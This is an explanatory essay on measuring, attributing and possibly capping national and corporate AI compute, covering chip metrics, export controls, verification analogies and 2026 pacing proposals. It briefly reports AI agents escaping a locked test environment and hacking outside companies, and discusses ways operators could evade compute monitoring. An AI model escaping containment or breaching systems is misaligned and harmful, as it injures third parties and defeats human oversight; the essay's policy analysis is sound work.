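# Tracking and limiting the total AI compute that countries and companies acquire

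## What total AI compute is and why some want it watched

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. For the most advanced systems, almost all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A country's or company's compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips it holds or can use at a given date. Proposals to track these stocks across countries, and in some versions to cap them, come mostly from people who want governments to be able to slow AI development. As of December 2026, no international body tracks them.

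### What the chips do and who has the use of them

An AI chip multiplies and adds large grids of numbers very quickly. One such chip, the H100, can perform about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second at the precision common in AI work. A large data centre links tens, or sometimes hundreds, of thousands of AI chips so they can share a single job.

AI compute is used for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds text, images or other data through a model, measures the model's errors and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce them, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, write code or carry out a task. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model answers millions of people around the clock. Developers also run their own models to generate training data and help with research,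 which makes the two uses harder to separate.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an AI company uses 64% of its compute for research and development aimed at more capable models and 19% for serving customers. Most of the rest is used for safety research and filters against misuse, or sits idle. The same chips can usually do any of this work, so counting them doesn't show what they are used for.

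AI chips are expensive and need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so many developers rent capacity from cloud companies instead of buying it. The largest owners of data centres, often called hyperscalers, include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. A developer in one country can rent chips located in a second country and owned by a company from a third, so records of chip purchases alone would miss that developer.

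A full account of AI compute would have to cover both governments and companies. The governments include national ones, with their armed forces and public laboratories, and sub-national ones, such as a province or US state that pays for its own computing centre. The companies include hyperscalers, smaller cloud firms, and AI developers that own or rent chips.

Computing capacity is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), while the work that goes into a training run is measured in total operations (FLOP). Similarly, a power station's capacity is rated in megawatts, and the energy it has delivered is measured in megawatt-hours. A compute stock is a capacity that grows with new purchases each year and shrinks as chips fail or are retired.

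### One training run, one data centre, or everything

Most AI laws that mention compute focus on single training runs. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. None of them forbids larger runs. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations, well above all of these thresholds.

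Rules can also apply to individual data centres. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An aggregate limit would apply to all the chips a company or country holds, regardless of their location or use. This differs from a limit on single sites or training runs. Suppose a company builds sites of 50,000 H100s each, half the size that the 2023 order made reportable. If the chips deliver 40% of their rated speed in training, one site performs about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. A 50-day run there uses about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. If the company grows from two such sites to twenty in three years, its total compute increases tenfold,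 even though each site and each 50-day run at a single site stays below the thresholds.

| | At the start | Three years later | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 9 × 10^25 operations | 9 × 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Largest data centre | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |
| Whole compute stock | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s | none |

No run and no site has crossed a threshold, yet the company has ten times as much compute. It can carry out twenty such runs at once, or operate ten times as many copies of a finished model. If it linked all its sites into one job without losing efficiency, it would pass 10^26 operations in about three days, compared with 58 days at a single site. Three days is a best case, because long-distance links make it hard to keep that efficiency. Still, the time the company would need to break the per-run rule has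 shrunk from weeks to days, and a regulator relying on the two thresholds would not see the change.

A limit on total compute would not replace rules on training, because a company well below the limit could still use all its compute for one very large training run.

### Why watch the totals

One reason is early warning. Chips have to arrive before the models that need them, and a government or company preparing a large push must first buy or rent capacity. Officials already keep score in something like this way. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that if American technology made up 80% of global compute in five years, "that's winning", as FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China* reported. (Sacks was counting whose technology the world uses, which is different from who holds the chips.)

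Total compute is an imprecise warning signal, though. A company's total may have grown because it has more customers. Capability also does not rise in proportion to compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind the leaders and reuse the leaders' efficiency gains. A count of Chinese chips would therefore understate what Chinese developers can do with them.

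Totals would also help governments enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Comparing an independent estimate of how many such chips China holds with the sales that the US government has licensed would give some idea of how many were smuggled in. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is among those who want tighter enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restates his support for "holding the line on export controls". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, lists three chip bills that Amodei backs in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

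The case I find people making most concretely concerns an agreement to slow down.

Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, propose that AI companies log how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. A cap would then limit the share going to more capable models to, say, 15%. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

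A cap on the share of compute a company may use for capability work is reliable only if the company's total is known. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a 15% cap. If it hides 30 units and reports 70, it can openly use 10.5 for capability work and secretly use the other 30, for a total of 40.5. Larsen and Dean give this kind of evasion as a reason for verified disclosure. A percentage cap also allows more capability work as a company's stock of compute grows. The company in their illustration uses 64 of every 100 units for capability work. The cap would reduce that to 15, but if the company's stock grew fivefold, it could use 75, more than it did before the cap.

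Whether other countries' totals matter depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Each side would then want to know how much compute the other has. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that frontier AI currently depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone attempting restraint some leverage.

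The remaining argument is that compute can concentrate power. An actor with a large share of the world's compute can run more AI systems as researchers, analysts or hackers than anyone else, and might do so secretly. Published totals would at least let others see early that compute was becoming concentrated. Governments outside the United States could read Sacks's 80% figure as a measure of their own dependence.

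### Why leave them alone

Counting, inspecting and reconciling compute holdings costs money, and fixed costs are hardest on small firms. A cut-off of several thousand chips would spare most of them but leave small holdings out of the accounts. The cut-off would also become outdated unless someone kept revising it. HotAir complains that a threshold of 10^25 operations, in draft legislation it attributes to Anthropic, is now about 1% of what a frontier model takes and so covers developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

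Companies and governments have reasons to keep their compute totals private. Competitors can learn a good deal about a company's next model from how much compute it has and when it bought it, and a government's figures may reveal something about its military plans. Recent experience with outside evaluators is discouraging. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have given them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

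How far monitoring becomes surveillance depends on what it records. A stock count needs to record only each chip, its owner and its location. The logs that Larsen and Dean want record much more, which can include each job's user, model, data and transcript. A count cannot distinguish compute used for capability research from compute used to serve customers, so anyone who wants to slow the research has a reason to ask for the logs as well. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz describes some opponents as crying "international tyranny" at any groundwork for a deal.

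Limits on total compute could also lock in whoever leads. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies can bear the burden of rules on AI development in general, but newcomers cannot. This concern applies with more force to ceilings on compute. If each ceiling were based on present holdings, the largest owner would stay the largest by law. Monitoring the totals does not have that effect, which is a reason to judge monitoring and limits separately.

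### The calls for pacing in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

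The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, does not mention chips or compute, let alone a limit on total compute. Its signers may have had international compute accounts in mind as one tool, but they left the choice of tools open.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. The November essay covered US legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.

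The last of its principles, on pacing itself, is the one that involves compute. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considers two methods: limiting the compute that companies devote to more capable models, or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers blocking, while Lifland favours the compute caps. Those caps would restrict only one use of compute, so the total could still grow. The export controls that Amodei supports come closer to limiting total compute, since they aim to restrict China's supply, but they set no ceiling for the United States or its companies.

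Sacks, by then co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that incumbents shape to their own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint about "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". In an earlier post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he had responded to the September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for permission. The signers of the July letter had already addressed that suggestion, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

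Sacks also wrote that China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". This may matter less than it seems for a purely American law. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, partly because each step in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, so giving up a large share of its compute would set it back less than one might expect. The objection is stronger against international accounts of compute, which without Chinese cooperation would have to rely on outside estimates for one of the stocks that other governments most want to know.

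## How compute compares with other resources that states try to track

Outsiders can estimate a country's compute without its help only if the chips, or the buildings that hold them, are hard to hide. How hard they are to hide depends partly on physics and partly on who makes the chips. Advocates of tracking often say that compute is unusually easy to observe, which is true compared with most of the other things AI developers need but much less clear compared with plutonium or warships.

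### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders can detect compute, its holder can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and very few firms make it. Much later work repeats this argument.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. A system of eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. The owner also needs an industrial building, permits and a grid connection. But an owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose computers, so a satellite photograph of a big building with cooling equipment doesn't establish how much AI compute is inside.

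Withholding compute works because a chip is a physical object with a limited speed. Whoever holds it controls its power supply and network connection, and can cut a user off by disconnecting either. Two users can't both have all of a chip's capacity at once. Information is harder to withhold, because anyone can easily copy a research paper once it is online, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

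Chips are manufactured to known specifications, so measuring compute is straightforward in principle. An inspector can count the chips and look up each model's speed, memory and connection bandwidth. An accounting system could also ignore nearly all the world's electronics, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

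There are few producers because the machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Newcomers therefore struggle to enter, and supply grows slowly. Some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control.

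### Compute and the other inputs to AI

Besides compute, AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people, money and electricity. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they don't rate any other input they consider "high" on even one. But they leave out money and electricity, which governments and companies have measured for much longer than compute.

| Input | Can an outsider see it? | Can an outsider count it? | Can an outsider trace its transfer? | Can anyone deny it? |
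|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Large clusters, usually; chips in storage, no | Yes, with access to sites or records | Partly; resale makes it harder | Yes, while few firms make them |
| Data | Rarely, unless public | Its volume, but not its value | Rarely | Only before it leaks or its owner publishes it |
| Algorithms | Rarely, unless public | Roughly, by the compute they save | Rarely | Only while they stay secret |
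| Skilled people | Partly, through employers and publications | Heads, but not ability | Partly, through job moves and visas | Partly; civil liberties set limits |
| Money | Listed companies' spending, yes; secret budgets, no | Yes, with access to accounts | Often, through banks | Partly, through sanctions |
| Electricity | Large grid connections, yes | Yes, with a meter | Yes, along fixed lines | From the grid, yes; on-site generators get round this |

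No amount of inspection would reliably show whether someone has copied a dataset or an algorithm, because copying leaves the original in place. Chips are easier to track, since an auditor who finds 900 where the records list 1,000 knows that 100 are missing.

Money and electricity are at least as easy to count as compute, but neither is specific to AI. A technology company's capital spending may cover offices and warehouses as well as chips, and a government can include a chip purchase in its defence budget.

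Electricity use is a closer guide to compute. A supply of 100 megawatts would run about 78,000 H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. More efficient chips would provide more compute from the same power, so the estimate depends on knowing which chips are in the building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

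I would therefore narrow the usual claim. Compute is at once countable, fairly specific to AI, and impossible to copy for free, although it is not the easiest input to see or count. Electricity and spending data are useful mainly as checks on compute figures.

### Fissile material, weapons and emissions

Proposals for international AI rules often borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private developers. The objections about economy-wide use and private development also apply to chips, while the one about AI being digital applies more to models and code.

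The table compares AI chips with fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon) and two non-nuclear resources.

| | AI chips | Fissile material | Warships, combat aircraft and tanks | Greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can detect | Power use and heat at large sites | Radiation at close range; some large plants | Size, shape and armament | Gas concentrations; large plumes |
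| What they count | Chips and their rated speed | Weight and enrichment | Units or tonnage | Mostly fuel use, multiplied by standard factors |
| Ordinary civilian uses | Many | Few, mainly energy and research | Few, though civilian cousins are common | A by-product of most economic activity |
| Use from another country | Easy, over a network | Requires moving it | Usually requires moving it | Does not apply |
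| Useful or harmful life | Years | Many decades | Decades | Centuries for some gases |
| Sources | A few firms | A limited number of plants | Many firms | Billions of engines, boilers, farms and factories |

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, which is the usual comparison. A chip processes data, much as a centrifuge processes uranium. Inspectors who know a country's enrichment capacity can calculate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A chip count allows a similar calculation for a training run.

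Detectors at a port can pick up some nuclear material by its radiation, and inspectors can match that radiation to the material's chemical properties, but a switched-off AI chip in a crate emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics.

Accounts of nuclear material have also been incomplete, even though its radiation helps inspectors detect it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but that an earlier system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones.

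Controlling chips also gives less lasting protection than controlling uranium, because leaks do more damage in AI. Someone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it with far fewer chips than its developer used to create it, whereas a government that obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compared 24 military technologies on two scales: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped their tonnage without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could see heavy guns and armour. Civilian and military nuclear programmes look much alike, but nuclear technology is not widely used, so governments could let inspectors in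 without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces.

States have reached almost no agreements on technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s, US officials said they couldn't verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same problem and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it.

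A limit on total compute would avoid part of this problem because it would count every AI chip, whatever its use. Inspectors would still have to tell AI chips from other chips, but they wouldn't have to decide which ones are military. But the limit would also restrict chips that serve hospitals, banks and shops, so a government would give up more by accepting it than earlier governments did by scrapping battleships.

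*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier compute between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The paper is about limits on training, but counting chips would not remove the fear of spying either. Inspectors would still see some of the secrets at risk, such as which sites support national security work.

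Emissions are a better comparison for accounts this broad. Countries calculate most of their emissions from records of fuel use rather than measuring them at every source, and scientists can check the world total against the concentration of gases in the atmosphere. A similar check is possible for compute, because the chips that all countries hold can't exceed the number that factories have made. Only a few factories make them, so the total made is much easier to obtain than any one country's holdings.

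### Remote use, ageing and growth

A bomb-maker must have plutonium on site, but an AI developer can use chips located elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips. Border inspectors would see no chips move when a foreign customer takes over a cluster.

Chips also become outdated quickly. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so the same money buys roughly four to six times as much after five years. Accounts that counted old and new chips equally would soon be misleading. But an old gap in the accounts also matters less over time, because a hidden store of chips becomes less powerful relative to new ones every year, while hidden plutonium remains usable for generations.

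Rapid growth makes compute harder to track. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, mostly because developers used more chips, though the total stock of compute may not have grown at the same pace. If a country's stock doubles in a year, half of what inspectors find at an annual count is new since the last one. Errors in recording new purchases would then quickly outweigh errors in the old inventory. The world's stock of fissile material changes much more slowly, which gives inspectors time to correct mistakes.

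### Capacity and use

A chip count gives an upper limit on how much computation the owner could have done. Running at full speed for a year, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for about three training runs at today's frontier. The owner may have completed three such runs, one such run and a lot of inference, or no such runs.

A count of an actor's chips puts a ceiling on how much computation it could have done, and is most informative when that ceiling is low. An actor with 10,000 H100s and no rented capacity could not have completed a run of 10^27 operations within a year, even in secret. The count can't establish what the actor did below the ceiling.

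Governments tracking nuclear programs had the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe quote a US official who wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but usually couldn't tell what went on inside without inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. A count of chip stocks helps with undeclared uses because it may reveal missing chips and gives a total that usage records have to match. It does not help check that a declared model has passed its safety tests. Much of the technology for that check does not exist yet or has not been tested against determined attempts to defeat it.

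Some methods of monitoring how compute is used already work when the operator cooperates. Ansari cites software that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. No one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to classify workloads this way if the operator is a well-resourced state, although temporary access to the operator's code might help.

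An operator can also split a job into pieces. According to a calculation that Ansari cites, training BLOOM, an open language model, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

Inference is harder to monitor than training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes strict limits on AI development, acknowledges that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. The paper treats this as somewhat less worrying because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance such research substantially. That reason is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research.

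*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can obtain frontier capabilities without further training by using more compute when a model answers. A monitor could look for unusually heavy inference, but the amount of compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Total capacity is a cruder measure, but it avoids the first problem because it includes chips used for inference as well as training.

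### What depends on few firms making the chips

A large data centre's power use and its owner's ability to disconnect a user don't depend on who made the chips. Even if twenty countries made advanced AI chips, an inspector inside the building could still count the chips there.

If AI chip production spread to many producers, compute would be harder to track and limit. A monitor could no longer work out the world total from the output of a few factories, and would have to track sales from many producers. Denying chips to a country would require agreement from enough producers that the others couldn't make up the shortfall.

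Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. If production spread, chip tracking, which they consider the more reliable method, would therefore lose more of its effectiveness than searching would.

Export controls may hasten that spread. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting China's access to AI chips gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, although they expect this to be extremely difficult. Ansari thinks the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is already shrinking. One such control, a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, would by one estimate take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. One reason to start with a simple list of chips and their owners is that it needs no new hardware.

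Cheaper or more scattered hardware could also make compute harder to track. In distributed training, chips in different places work on the same model and exchange data less often than chips in a single data centre. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. In one run, the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes. If these methods keep up with the frontier, Ansari argues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

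Total compute is easier to track when developers train on specialised AI chips than when they use consumer hardware. If a developer spreads a run over twenty small data centres full of AI chips, each site is harder to find, but a complete record of chip sales would still include all the chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into parts that consumer machines can handle, so that networks of small actors could build capable models. If this worked at the frontier, a full count would have to include gaming chips in people's homes. States could no longer track only a small, specialised class of hardware, and keeping the count would come much closer to surveillance of ordinary computing.

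## Choosing a unit and deciding whose compute it is

Measuring how much AI compute each country or company has requires a common unit for different chips and a rule for deciding whose chips they are. The rule matters more. Changing the unit can alter the count for one of Nvidia's newest chips by half, but changing the rule can reduce OpenAI's total from well over a million H100-equivalents to almost none.

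### TPP and the H100-equivalent

The unit in American export law, total processing performance (TPP), comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The formula starts from the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention that counts as two operations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, and in symbols it is

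TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the bit length gives 15,832 in both cases, because it cancels the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

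The other common unit is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculates it by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. On this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 gives a rough number of H100s. A withdrawn US rule would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The 12 million TPP in a November 2026 rule on rented chips equals about 750 H100s. The table compares the two units, using National Law Review's TPP figures and the manufacturers' 8-bit ratings.

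| Chip | TPP | H100s, by TPP | H100s, by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The units give consistent results until the B300, which Nvidia designed to be especially fast on 4-bit numbers. It performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and multiplying 13,500 by 4 bits gives 54,000. At 8 bits, it is no faster than the B200. Whether the 4-bit or 8-bit figure is fairer depends on how much useful work developers can do with 4-bit numbers.

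The same chip can also have two ratings. Epoch AI counts each chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers as 2.53 H100-equivalents, while the TPP figure for that chip implies 2.27, because Nvidia rates it higher in that server. Marketing figures can differ more because, as Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains, some companies quote "sparse" speeds, which rely on techniques that let a chip skip part of the arithmetic, often with some loss of accuracy. The H100's sparse rating is double its dense one. TPP and H100-equivalents both use dense speeds, so a country that took its figures from sales brochures could report twice the compute it has. Countries that share their compute accounts would need to agree on one table of chip ratings.

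### What a single figure hides

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it about 40% faster. This matters most in inference, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each word or part of a word, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a January 2026 US rule on sales to China has criteria for a chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its memory) as well as its TPP. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advises exporters to have laboratories verify memory and connection speed along with TPP.

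Under the November 2026 rule, "aggregate TPP" is the sum of the chips' individual scores and does not reflect how the chips are networked. 10,000 chips in one well-connected data center therefore count the same as 10,000 spread across fifty towns, even though the first group could train a large model much more easily.

Rated speed also doesn't measure use. A chip delivering 40% of its rated speed counts the same as one delivering 20% or one still in its crate. This is only a limited problem for a stock account, because the owner of the idle chip could plug it in next month. A five-year-old H100 also keeps its rating until it fails or someone retires it, so the accounts have to record retirements.

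### Designing chips to suit the unit

Manufacturers can design chips to get around a measure, as Nvidia has done twice. The US rules of October 2022 applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China, with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the connection test a year later with one based on performance density, roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. Nvidia then produced the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than the H800 but has plenty of memory.

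Under a limit counted in TPP, a buyer could have 6.7 H20s for every H100, because the H20's TPP is only 2,368. Together, those 6.7 chips can read about eight times as much memory per second as the one H100. A company that mainly runs finished models could therefore stay within its limit and serve many more users than its TPP total suggests.

Setting a minimum score for counting a chip would create a second loophole, since manufacturers could sell large numbers of chips just below it. BIS addressed this in 2023 by requiring exporters to notify it about certain chips in a "gray zone" under the main threshold. A joint account could have a similar rule, and could publish total memory bandwidth alongside total H100-equivalents so that a stock with many H20s would stand out.

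No unit is likely to last. Until 2006 the United States rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) abandoned it because it could not keep up with changes in computer design and gave cheap, widely available machines ratings too close to those of specialised supercomputers. Total processing performance (TPP) replaced a unit that had lasted only a year, after exporters complained that nobody had defined an "operation". It is safest to record the model and number of chips and calculate the total from them, so that accountants can recalculate every earlier year when the unit changes.

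Companies often state their compute in gigawatts instead. OpenAI does, but Epoch AI is not certain whether OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, which could draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power. Compute per megawatt also varies by chip. GB200s provide nearly 1.8 times as much as H100s, by Epoch's figures for server power.

### One data centre, several possible holders

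Take a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Singaporean company owns the building and the chips, and a Malaysian contractor operates them. The only customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, which has rented everything for three years.

| Basis | Who holds the 10,000 H100s | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Inspection of the site |
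| Legal owner | The Malaysian subsidiary | Purchase records |
| Owner's ultimate parent | The Singaporean company | Company registers |
| Operator | The Malaysian contractor | Operating contract |
| User | The developer's subsidiary, with its headquarters in Singapore | Rental contract |
| User's ultimate parent | The Chinese developer | Company registers |

All six answers are correct. The United States is not one of them, even though an American company designed the chips and US export law still applies to them in Malaysia. Its power over supply lets it influence where the chips go, but does not give it use of them.

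Location is the easiest basis to verify, because an inspector can visit and count the chips. It also shows which government could shut the site down. But Malaysia can't train a model on chips that somebody else has rented for three years. Ownership is usually visible in company records, and the owner can decline to renew the lease. Until the lease ends, the Chinese developer renting the chips decides how to use them, so anyone worried about who could build a powerful model would want to count compute by who uses it. But the user is the easiest to disguise, through a shell company or a reseller.

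Control of the chips, meaning the ability to redirect or stop them, is therefore divided among several parties. BIS met the same difficulty in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), noting that different parties may own a data centre, own its computing equipment, provide its security and have access to the compute.

American law has moved down the table over time. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023, supplying advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies has required a licence even when the subsidiaries operate outside China. The rules on renting chips were less settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the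 rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now covers data centres abroad that give companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent "direct or indirect" access to a significant amount of compute. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS treats a site's switch to such use as a transfer, even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. Accounts that assign compute to whoever uses it would also need to record changes of user as transfers. If a Thai bank took over the Malaysian lease, 10,000 H100s would move from China's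 total to Thailand's, even though the chips stayed where they were.

### How chips get counted twice, or not at all

Suppose Malaysia reports the 10,000 H100s because they are on its soil, Singapore because its company owns them, and China because its company uses them. The three reports add up to 30,000. If each government instead picks the basis that suits it, Malaysia could report only what Malaysian companies use, Singapore only what is inside Singapore, and China only what Chinese companies own. The same chips would then add up to zero. Every chip should appear once under each basis, and nobody should add totals from different bases.

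Resale also causes double counting, even when every company reports on the same basis. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. If the small cloud company, Microsoft and the final customer all list that capacity as theirs to use, it is counted three times. Intermediaries should report the capacity they resell as passed on.

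Compute accounting also needs a rule for joint ventures. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes a US rule, suspended in November 2025, that extended export restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they held 50% or more, separately or together. If a venture's chips were assigned to each owner with at least a 50% stake, they would be counted twice when there were two equal owners and not at all when there were four. Dividing the chips among the partners in proportion to their stakes avoids both errors.

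Majority tests for users have a similar weakness. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS considers an older control to apply when a restricted company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of the use. A yes-or-no test works for deciding whether a shipment needs a licence, but in an account of who has how much compute, it would assign a whole data centre to a customer with 60% of it and ignore a customer with 40%. The capacity each customer has reserved is a better guide to its share.

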